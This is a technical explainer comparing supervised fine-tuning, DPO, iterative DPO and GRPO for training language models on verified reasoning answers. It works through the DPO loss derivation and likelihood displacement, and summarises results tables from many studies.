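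In theory, SFT shouldn't need failing answers, because a model that fit the passing answers exactly would give failing ones no probability. Real models don't fit them exactly, partly because a failing solution often shares most of its text with a passing one. Suppose both solutions set up an equation in the same way and differ only in a sign near the end. SFT makes the shared lines more likely, which raises the probability of the failing solution too. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that as SFT raised the log-probability of passing answers in Llama 2 70B Chat, the log-probability of failing answers rose to nearly the same level.

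DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening text the answers share contributes equally to both and cancels, and the training signal comes entirely from the text after they diverge.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the trained model's probability of answer y, p₀(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. A positive number β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the reference. The goal is to maximise

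Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The best possible model has a simple form:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp[r(y) / β] / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β · log[p\*(y) / p₀(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting that into the goal reduces it to β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*). Training can't change β · log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at p = p\*.

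With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, p\* multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that β, a pass rate of 30% would rise to 99.99%. As β shrinks, p\* approaches the reference model's distribution with the failures removed, which is exactly the target of verified SFT. The reinforcement learning objective behind DPO therefore leads to almost the same model as verified SFT, and the practical differences come from how each method trains toward it.

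Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is σ[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves a margin m that a program can calculate from the two models' log-probabilities:

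m = β · { log[p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)] }.

The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), which is small when the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one much more strongly than the reference model does. The model's implicit reward for an answer is β · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to avoid training a separate reward model on human preferences. A loop with an answer checker doesn't need a reward model anyway, so the main benefit of DPO there is that it can train on a fixed set of pairs without sampling new answers during training.

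### The gradient, beta and the reference model

The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻)].

The y⁺ term is the ordinary SFT update on the chosen answer, and the y⁻ term is the same update with its sign reversed, applied to the rejected answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO into these positive and negative components and notes that the split also holds for each batch of pairs sampled from the current model.

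Both components share the weight σ(−m). At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so the margin m is zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight shrinks as m grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

Beta controls how quickly the weight on each pair fades. To produce a margin of 1.8, the gap between the two log-probabilities must grow by 18 at β = 0.1 but only by 3.6 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore usually keeps the model closer to the reference, because the weight fades after a smaller change.

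The reference model sets the zero point for every pair. Even if it already favours the passing answer by 30 units of log-probability, the pair starts at m = 0 with the same weight as any other. DPO rewards improvement over the reference, so it can keep training the model on pairs it was already getting right. On-policy samples limit this waste in a loop, since the model recently produced every rejected answer.

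### How the loss can fall as the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose β = 0.1 and both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −50. After some training, the chosen answer is at −52 and the rejected one at −70.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −50 | −52 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −50 | −70 |
| Margin m | 0 | 0.1 × (−2 + 20) = 1.8 |
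| Loss, −log σ(m) | 0.693 | 0.153 |
| Weight, σ(−m) | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The loss has fallen by more than three quarters, yet the model is now about seven times less likely to write the correct answer in the pair. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Part of the gradient raises the probability of the correct answer, but the part that lowers the probability of the rejected answer changes weights that both answers depend on, and this can reduce the correct answer's probability by more than the first part raises it.

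Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this experimentally in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer and another answer similar in meaning became more likely, and the rejected answer became less likely. After one step on a whole dataset of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this drop partly to similarities between answers, which let an update for one pair affect the answers in another.

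Displacement can be harmless. A maths problem has many correct write-ups, and if the lost probability goes to other correct ones, the pass rate can still rise. But the loss does not specify where the probability should go. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes models trained to refuse unsafe requests, in which probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. The problem was worst when the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers were similar, and removing the most similar pairs prevented it. In a verifier-guided loop, the same filtering could remove near-misses, which may be the most informative failures.

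The more common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues add −α · log p(y⁺) divided by the answer's length in tokens, with α = 1. If the chosen answer in the example has 100 tokens, this term pulls its log-probability up with a constant strength of 0.01. DPO's own pull is β · σ(−m), which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.014 at a margin of 1.8. Beyond a margin of about 2.2, it is weaker than the SFT term's. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on grade-school maths, the chosen answers became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the added term.

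### A loss with no finite minimum

DPO was designed for human preferences, and people disagree. If 90% of judges prefer one answer to another, the average loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.9, which means a margin m of about 2.2. Training past that point raises the loss, because σ(m) then exceeds the share of judges who prefer that answer.

A deterministic verifier removes this stopping point because a passing answer always beats a failing one. The best value of σ(m) is then 1, which no finite margin can reach. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.153 at a margin of 1.8 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The same is true of a whole dataset if the model is flexible enough to separate all the pairs at once.

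Kim and colleagues' results lead to the same conclusion. They prove that, ignoring how updating one answer affects others, a training step makes an answer more likely whenever its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate the model predicts. A passing answer wins every comparison with a failing one, but the model always predicts a win rate below 100%, so the passing answer's probability keeps rising. By the same rule, a failing answer's probability keeps falling.

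The KL penalty in the original objective no longer limits how far the margins grow either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between a pass and a fail means the pass wins only 73% of comparisons. If the labels always favour the pass, the implied reward gap is infinite, and no value of β can offset that. The choice of β still affects how fast the margins grow, but the number of training steps, the learning rate and the developer's decision to stop determine how large they get. Pang and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 5,000 steps per round and chose the best checkpoint using held-out problems. Stopping too late is one way DPO can over-optimise against a faulty verifier.

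### Building pairs and resetting the reference

Each round of an iterative DPO loop needs a new set of pairs. *LegalDrill* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in small models, notes that a stronger teacher model can help produce them. Kim and colleagues also allow other training, such as SFT, between rounds.

Eight samples with three passes and five failures allow 15 pairs, so a developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each grade-school problem and made 10 pairs from them. Their script goes through the lists of passes and failures in parallel, returning to the top of either list when it reaches the end. A prompt with one pass and 29 failures therefore gives 10 pairs with the same chosen answer and different rejected ones. Every usable prompt contributes about the same number of pairs, which avoids the bias towards easy prompts that SFT has without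 a per-prompt cap.

When answers have numerical scores, the size of the gap between the two answers in a pair matters too. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, scored them with a trained scorer, and kept every pair whose score gap exceeded a threshold. On two tests of conversational ability with GPT-4 as the judge, training on these pairs worked better than using only the best and worst answers, which beat SFT on the best answer. Pairing the best answer with a random one left the model worse than before on one of the tests, probably because the random answer was sometimes good. A pass/fail verifier creates a similar risk when it wrongly rejects a correct answer.

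Resetting the reference at the start of each round returns every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, so β restrains the model within a round but not across the loop. After five rounds, the model can be far from where it started even if each round moved it only a little. But the reset helps when the samples are new, because mistakes that DPO has already suppressed stop appearing and the next pairs contain those that remain.

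### Results from iterative preference training

The best-known early test of such a loop, by Pang and colleagues, compared the main options on the same kind of data, though it used a 70-billion-parameter model, well above the small-model range. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. The GSM8K results come from four rounds of the loop, and the others come from three.

| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
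|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with SFT term, final round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both maths tests and brought no gain on MATH. With the SFT term added, DPO beat SFT on all three tests, by 7.9 points on GSM8K but only 0.9 on MATH. Running SFT first and then plain DPO was not an effective substitute, reaching only 60.3% on GSM8K. These results are evidence for training on successes and failures together, and against using plain DPO to do it. They are weaker evidence about repeated rounds, because the SFT comparison stopped after one.

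Doubling the number of pairs in a single round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while running a second round instead raised it to 78.0%. Failures also ran short on ARC, where the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though the team raised the sampling temperature to 1.3 for the last round to produce more wrong answers.

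### Finding the step that went wrong

A failed solution may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. DPO lowers the probability of everything after the point where the failed solution diverges from the passing one, including any sound reasoning. Setlur and colleagues think this is why ordinary DPO often disappoints on maths, and they tested a more precise version on models with 7 billion parameters.

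GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the training problems and worked solutions. The first experiment measured how SFT on those solutions improves with more data. The error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples, so doubling the data cut errors by about 10% and 3%, respectively. Replacing the supplied solutions with verified solutions from the fine-tuned model itself worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But adding more verified solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping and could make the model worse, because some of them contained irrelevant or wrong steps despite a correct final answer, and SFT reinforced those steps.

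Ordinary DPO, which paired a supplied solution with a complete failed attempt, barely improved with more problems. The alternative, per-step DPO, looks for the "first pit" in a failed attempt, which is the first step from which the model, if it continues, will on average reach a wrong answer. The rejected answer is the attempt cut off at that step, so training targets the mistake rather than the steps after it.

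Per-step DPO matched the accuracy that SFT on the supplied solutions would reach with eight times as much data. If the measured trends held over that range, this means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. Verified SFT matched the accuracy of SFT on twice as much supplied data, so per-step DPO was four times as data-efficient as verified SFT. Setlur and colleagues also show that per-step DPO is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A step that appears in lucky solutions but doesn't help gets little credit, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of verified SFT.

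The extra precision requires more compute. Checking a ten-step failure with eight continuations per step takes 80 more samples. This may be practical with a small model and a fast answer checker, but it would be slow with a circuit simulator or a large test suite.

### DPO-VP and the cost of reinforcement learning

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, asked whether repeated DPO could replace reinforcement learning for developers with little hardware. They trained their model, DPO-VP, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, using pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Accuracy levelled off after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 and finally to 1.2 to get more varied samples.

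SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR are reinforcement learning models that started from the same base model, also with 8,000 problems and pass/fail rewards.

| Model | Average of five maths tests | MATH-500 | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 32.0% | 64.8% | – |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8% | 77.2% | 32 H100s for 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | 47.7% | 79.8% | 8 A100s for 1 day |
| DPO-VP | 48.2% | 74.8% | 4 A800s for about 1 day |

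DPO-VP used about 4 processor-days, compared with 8 for PURE-VR and 48 for SimpleRL-Zero, and the H100 is also a faster chip. The whole process can run on one 80-gigabyte processor in about three days, which may be reason enough for someone with only one processor to choose it.

The evidence for equal accuracy is weaker than the averages suggest. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero. AMC 2023, where DPO-VP did best relative to the others, has only 40. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, DPO-VP trailed the two reinforcement learning models by 2.4 and 5.0 points. DPO appears to have achieved most of the gain at a fraction of the cost.

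Results also depended heavily on the starting model. In a separate experiment with one round of DPO on correct and incorrect answers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.0% on average over four maths tests, compared with 62.5% after SFT on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 49.0% to 53.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B went only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues suggest that Llama gained little because it lacked habits such as checking its own work, which DPO can strengthen but does not create.

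The pass@k results fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 with one answer per problem rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but its pass@8 barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. DPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not increase the number it could solve within eight tries. Tu and colleagues say that DPO lacks the exploration needed to keep improving the model in longer training.

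### Choosing more informative failures

If preference training helps because of what a model learns from failures, choosing those failures carefully should improve it. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, using hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look nearly right.

Their MathVerifier compares each solution with a reference solution and gives it an error score on six dimensions:

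- whether the content of the steps matches the reference
- whether steps are missing or redundant
- whether the steps come in a sensible order
- whether any step contradicts an earlier one or the problem
- whether errors in the formulas are conceptual or only arithmetic slips
- whether the final answer is right.

In one of their examples, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total as $10.80 but then subtracts $12 from $20 to get $8. It scores 1.0 for the wrong final answer, 0.41 for logical inconsistency, and at most 0.12 on the other dimensions. A weighted sum gives an overall "wrongness" of about 0.37, within the 0.3 to 0.7 range that the team used to select hard negatives. The team started with about 600,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, discarded those that were trivially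 right or hopelessly wrong, and ended up with about 10,000 pairs.

Each pair also receives a weight based on how wrong the solution is, how unsure the model is of the final answer, and how improbable the text is under the model. This weighting probably has little effect, because the formula moves each weight only 30% of the way from 1 to its calculated value. A pair with twice the average raw weight therefore counts 1.3 times as much as an average one. The weighting also works against the selection, which favors failures that the model is confident about.

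| Starting model, 1.5 billion parameters | Test | No DPO | DPO on random pairs | DPO on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Same model after SFT on maths | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

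Random pairs lowered MATH accuracy for all three models, while hard negatives raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. On GSM8K, hard negatives raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points over the starting models. The differences are larger than the variation between training seeds. Lu, Zhu and Yu think random pairs do more damage on MATH because its problems are more complex and varied, so correct answers more often come with bad reasoning and wrong answers with good reasoning.

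The comparison shows that the choice of pairs matters, but not how much the failures contributed. The natural control would have been a model trained with SFT on only the chosen answers from the same 10,000 pairs. The experiment was also a single pass over another model's solutions, so it did not test a loop. MathVerifier also needs a worked solution to compare against, and many developers use these loops to avoid needing worked solutions.

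Tu and colleagues found an easier way to get hard negatives. They used a trained scorer to rate each step of a solution, then chose wrong answers that the scorer had rated highly. Trained on pairs with these negatives, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.0% on the four maths tests, compared with 62.8% when they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. DPO trained the model to avoid the overrated answers, which SFT could only have discarded.

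### Combining the two methods

A loop can use both supervised and preference-based training. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, an undated study of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, alternates between them on about 700 simple arithmetic problems. The small model answers a problem, and a script checks the result and its format. If the answer fails, a stronger model points out the errors and rewrites it. Once the rewritten answer passes, the small model is trained with DPO on the failed and corrected answers, optionally followed by SFT on the corrected one. It then tries the problem again, for up to five cycles.

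With Amazon's Nova Premier as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 83.1% to 88.3% on GSM8K, and from 40.7% to 53.3% on a task of joining the last letters of words. It gained only 1.2 points on MATH-500, and its pass@10 on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. Repetition seemed to improve the reasoning. In a manual check of 164 cases, 23 of the first corrected answers reached the right result through flawed logic, compared with 8 of the last.

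These gains are hard to attribute to DPO. The chosen answers came from a much stronger model, so the small model was partly learning from a teacher. In the same study, SFT alone on the data from this process often performed nearly as well as the full procedure. The process may be most useful for turning failures into SFT targets when a strong teacher is available.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator only on successes and used the failures to train a second model that ranks the generator's solutions. In each of three rounds, a Llama 2 or Code Llama model with 7 or 13 billion parameters generated 16 solutions per problem, and an answer key or unit tests scored them. SFT on the correct solutions produced the next generator. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions produced the ranker, whose score for a solution is the probability it assigns to that solution.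 In use, the generator produces 64 candidates and the ranker picks one.

This raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points on maths and 4 to 12 points on programming over earlier self-training and ranking methods. Some of that gain comes from extra compute, since the self-trained models without a ranker gave only one answer per problem. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a fairer comparison on maths, and the ranker also beat it with up to 64 candidates. Later rounds improved the ranker more than the model that writes the answers.

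Hosseini and colleagues also tested how well the DPO-trained ranker could write solutions itself. Within 2,000 training updates, it had become much better at picking correct solutions, but its own accuracy at solving problems had begun to fall, at all three values of β they tried. We would expect this from the worked example, because a wider gap between right and wrong answers is enough for ranking them, but writing solutions also requires the right answers to stay likely. Using separate models for writing and ranking avoids this conflict, though it requires generating and ranking 64 answers for every question.

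## The case that fresh samples matter more than the loss

Some researchers think the choice between SFT and DPO matters less than how often the loop draws new samples. A batch of answers shows which problems the model could solve and which mistakes it made at the time. After a few hundred updates, the model may have stopped making those mistakes and started making others that the batch doesn't contain. Further training on the batch then mostly targets mistakes the model no longer makes, whichever loss the developer uses.

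Methods differ in how often they sample. An offline method samples once, before training starts. A loop with rounds samples again after each round, typically after tens or hundreds of updates. Online reinforcement learning samples from the current model before every update, or every few updates. If fresh samples matter more than the loss, verified SFT and DPO should do nearly as well as reinforcement learning when they sample as often.

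### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, the most widely used online method for reasoning tasks, turns its comparison of the answers in a group into a number for each answer, called the advantage. If answer i has score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the token's probability.

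Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Rare outcomes get more weight, so a single pass among eight answers gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers pass or all eight fail, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. GRPO keeps sampling, so the set of prompts it learns from changes as the model improves.

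Most implementations use each batch of samples for several updates. Because the model changes between updates, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. The usual version clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so a token stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely in a passing answer or 20% less likely in a failing one. This keeps old samples from moving the model too far, but more and more of the batch goes unused.

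### GRPO and RFT on the same prompts

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning could match GRPO with the same prompts and verifier. The problems are synthetic. In one, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits and report the median. Each problem has a single whole-number answer, so the verifier makes very few errors.

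Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA. RFT sampled 192 answers to each prompt from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several epochs. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. The three prompt sets were 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the untrained model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. On the two larger sets, each method sampled 19,200 answers per run.

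Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training, and ran three seeds of each main combination. Chaudhry also searched for good RFT settings over 27 runs but used one existing GRPO recipe unchanged, so that poor tuning of RFT couldn't explain a GRPO lead.

| Training | Accuracy at temperature 0 | Accuracy at temperature 1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
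| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, curated prompts, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
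| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

At temperature 0, GRPO led RFT by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed prompts and 10.9 on the curated ones. Only the curated comparison was in the registered plan. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, but both methods had the same number of samples only in those two.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, no RFT version averaged above 29.7%, and GRPO trained on mixed prompts reached 58.0%. The RFT training data had few answers to hard problems. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT kept, because Chaudhry set no limit on answers per prompt.

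Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would let RFT close most of its gap with GRPO, since GRPO already ignores groups with identical scores. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set. Curation made little difference to GRPO. On the mixed prompts, the share of its groups with identical scores rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so GRPO was already filtering the prompts itself.

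The untrained model could solve 98% of problems within 64 attempts, and no form of training raised that figure. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had solved only occasionally, much as iterative DPO did in the DPO-VP experiments.

The two control runs, with one seed each, show that GRPO's gain depended on correct verdicts. Rewarding only the answer format, or rewarding answers at random, left the model less accurate at temperature 0 than before training. At temperature 1, however, the format-only reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of RFT did. RFT's gains at temperature 1 may therefore come mostly from better formatting.

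To test fresher samples, Chaudhry also ran RFT for three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling from the latest model each time. This closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, though the gain is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. GRPO still led by 7.7 points. It had drawn new samples 300 times rather than three, but it had also learned from failures, used a learning rate five times as high and seen more samples. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the remaining gap comes from freshness and how much from failures.

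The study covers one synthetic task and one model, trained only with LoRA. GRPO's answers were longer and hit the length limit more often, and truncated answers counted as failures. Truncation doesn't explain GRPO's lead, which would still be at least 6.0 points if every truncated RFT answer counted as correct. A bigger concern is that this form of RFT barely improved on the untrained model at temperature 0. A version with a cap on easy prompts, or with far more frequent sampling, might have done much better.

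### Filtered training with frequent sampling

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested such a version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. RAFT is verified SFT that samples from the current model in every iteration and continues training from its weights. Each iteration sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000. A variant, RAFT++, adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses.

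On three maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.3% after RAFT, 56.1% after RAFT++ and 56.3% after GRPO, up from 23.6% before training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 25.9%, 27.6% and 28.4%, up from 13.1%. Training only on successes came within a point of GRPO when the samples were fresh and the loss corrected for changes in the model since sampling. Chaudhry's much larger gap is consistent with the view that freshness matters, since RFT used old samples there, but the two studies also differ in the model, the task and the number of problems.

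Training on failures did seem to help later on. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. A model that uses only a few ways of solving a problem rarely produces a new one for the filter to accept.

They also found that training on some failures does harm. Reinforce, an older algorithm that GRPO builds on, scored a pass as +1 and a failure as −1 in these experiments, without subtracting the group's average. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, this scoring makes all of them less likely without indicating a better one. Dropping these prompts accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, while dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered. A version of Reinforce that dropped both all-pass and all-fail prompts scored 56.4% on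 the Qwen model, level with GRPO.

Iterative DPO averaged 48.8% on the same model, behind even plain RAFT. This is weak evidence against DPO's loss, because the DPO runs used a separate codebase.

### Changing how often DPO draws new samples

A more direct test keeps the loss the same and varies only the sampling. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One copy of the model wrote the answers while another trained, and the researchers copied the trained weights to the first after a set number of updates. They call the settings between fully offline and fully online training semi-online DPO.

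| Training | New weights for sampling | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO | never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO | every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO | every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates, instead of never, raised MATH-500 accuracy by 5.2 points. Refreshing it more often brought no clear further gain. With the same sampling frequency, DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on all three tests.

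Lanchantin and colleagues also found no clear improvement from several changes to the loss. They paired every passing answer with every failing one, combined the DPO and GRPO losses, and added an SFT term like the one that had helped a lot in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The SFT term had little to correct because the chosen answers did not become much less likely during training. Fresh samples may have prevented a larger drop, but the model and data also differed from Pang and colleagues'.

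Fresh samples mattered even more on open-ended chat prompts, where a trained scorer supplied the preferences. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate was 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% when the sampling model was at most ten updates old, and 83.1% with fully online DPO. Training was unstable when the researchers waited 100 updates before refreshing the sampling model. There were only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them about three times in those 100 updates.

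These results suggest that many small loops already sample often enough. With 4,500 training problems, one pair per problem and 64 pairs per update, one pass through the data takes about 70 updates. Sampling again after each pass is slightly more frequent than the 100-update setting that worked well on maths. Training for five passes before sampling again is much closer to offline training.

### Separating freshness from failures

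*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) comes closer than Chaudhry's experiment to separating the two explanations. Its models judge code rather than write it. For each problem, the model sees two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test, and has to pick that one without running them. Starting from reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the team removed on-policy data, failures and long reasoning traces one at a time. Every method got the same number of updates.

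GRPO used fresh samples and learned from both successes and failures. RAFT drew new samples after every update but learned only from successes. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, and an additional SFT run used only the successes from that set. The table gives the average accuracy on four test sets, where random guessing would score 32.1%.

| Training data | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
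| Offline, successes only (SFT) | 18.7% | 39.9% | 58.6% |
| Offline, successes and failures (DPO) | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Online, successes only (RAFT) | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Online, successes and failures (GRPO) | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

Freshness mattered most for the smallest model. GRPO beat DPO, which gives up fresh samples, by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. Its lead over RAFT, which gives up failures, stayed at 12 to 13 points at every size. For the two larger models, giving up failures therefore lowered scores more than giving up fresh samples, which is evidence against freshness as the main factor at those sizes.

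At 1.5 billion parameters, much of the DPO-trained model's deficit came from failing to finish its answers. It gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time and otherwise tended to keep writing without finishing. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, which put its score below random guessing. About 49% of its readable verdicts were right, compared with about 45% for GRPO, though it may have finished the easier cases more often.

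Reasoning traces mattered more in larger models. GRPO models that gave only short explanations scored 35.4%, 50.1% and 54.3%, so the drop in score from removing long reasoning grew from 9 points at the smallest size to 26 at the largest. Part of this drop came from a shorter length limit in training. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the same limit scored 62.7%.

At 14 billion parameters, GRPO cost about $37 per training step and DPO about $7, including the cost of creating the pairs. GRPO cost 5.2 times as much and was 6.7 points more accurate. The accuracy gap was smaller in a practical test, where the models chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The GRPO model chose correctly 24.8% of the time and the DPO model 23.8%, compared with 15.6% for random choices and 26.2% for perfect ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO saved only about a quarter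 of the cost, because creating the pairs was expensive even for small models.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RAFT scored 51.2% when it trained on every correct answer and 67.2% when it trained on at most five per prompt. Chaudhry's RFT had no such limit, so some of its deficit could come from too many easy examples rather than from old samples or the lack of incorrect answers.

These results may not carry over to models that write solutions, since judging and solving depend on partly different abilities. The runs also used a single seed. The offline pairs included answers from models of other sizes, so they differed from fresh samples in source as well as age.

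### How old samples can be

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tried GRPO with four updates per batch of samples instead of one. It scored 5 to 10 points lower, but it also used much tighter clipping, which may have caused some of the drop. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no clear drop in scores from waiting 100 updates with DPO.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found that GRPO's tolerance for old samples depends heavily on the loss. Their standard setting draws new samples every four updates, which means 1,024 draws in a run of 4,096 updates. They reduced the number of draws per run to four, first with the usual loss and then with a modified one.

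| Average of five maths tests | GRPO, 1,024 draws | GRPO, 4 draws | Modified GRPO, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
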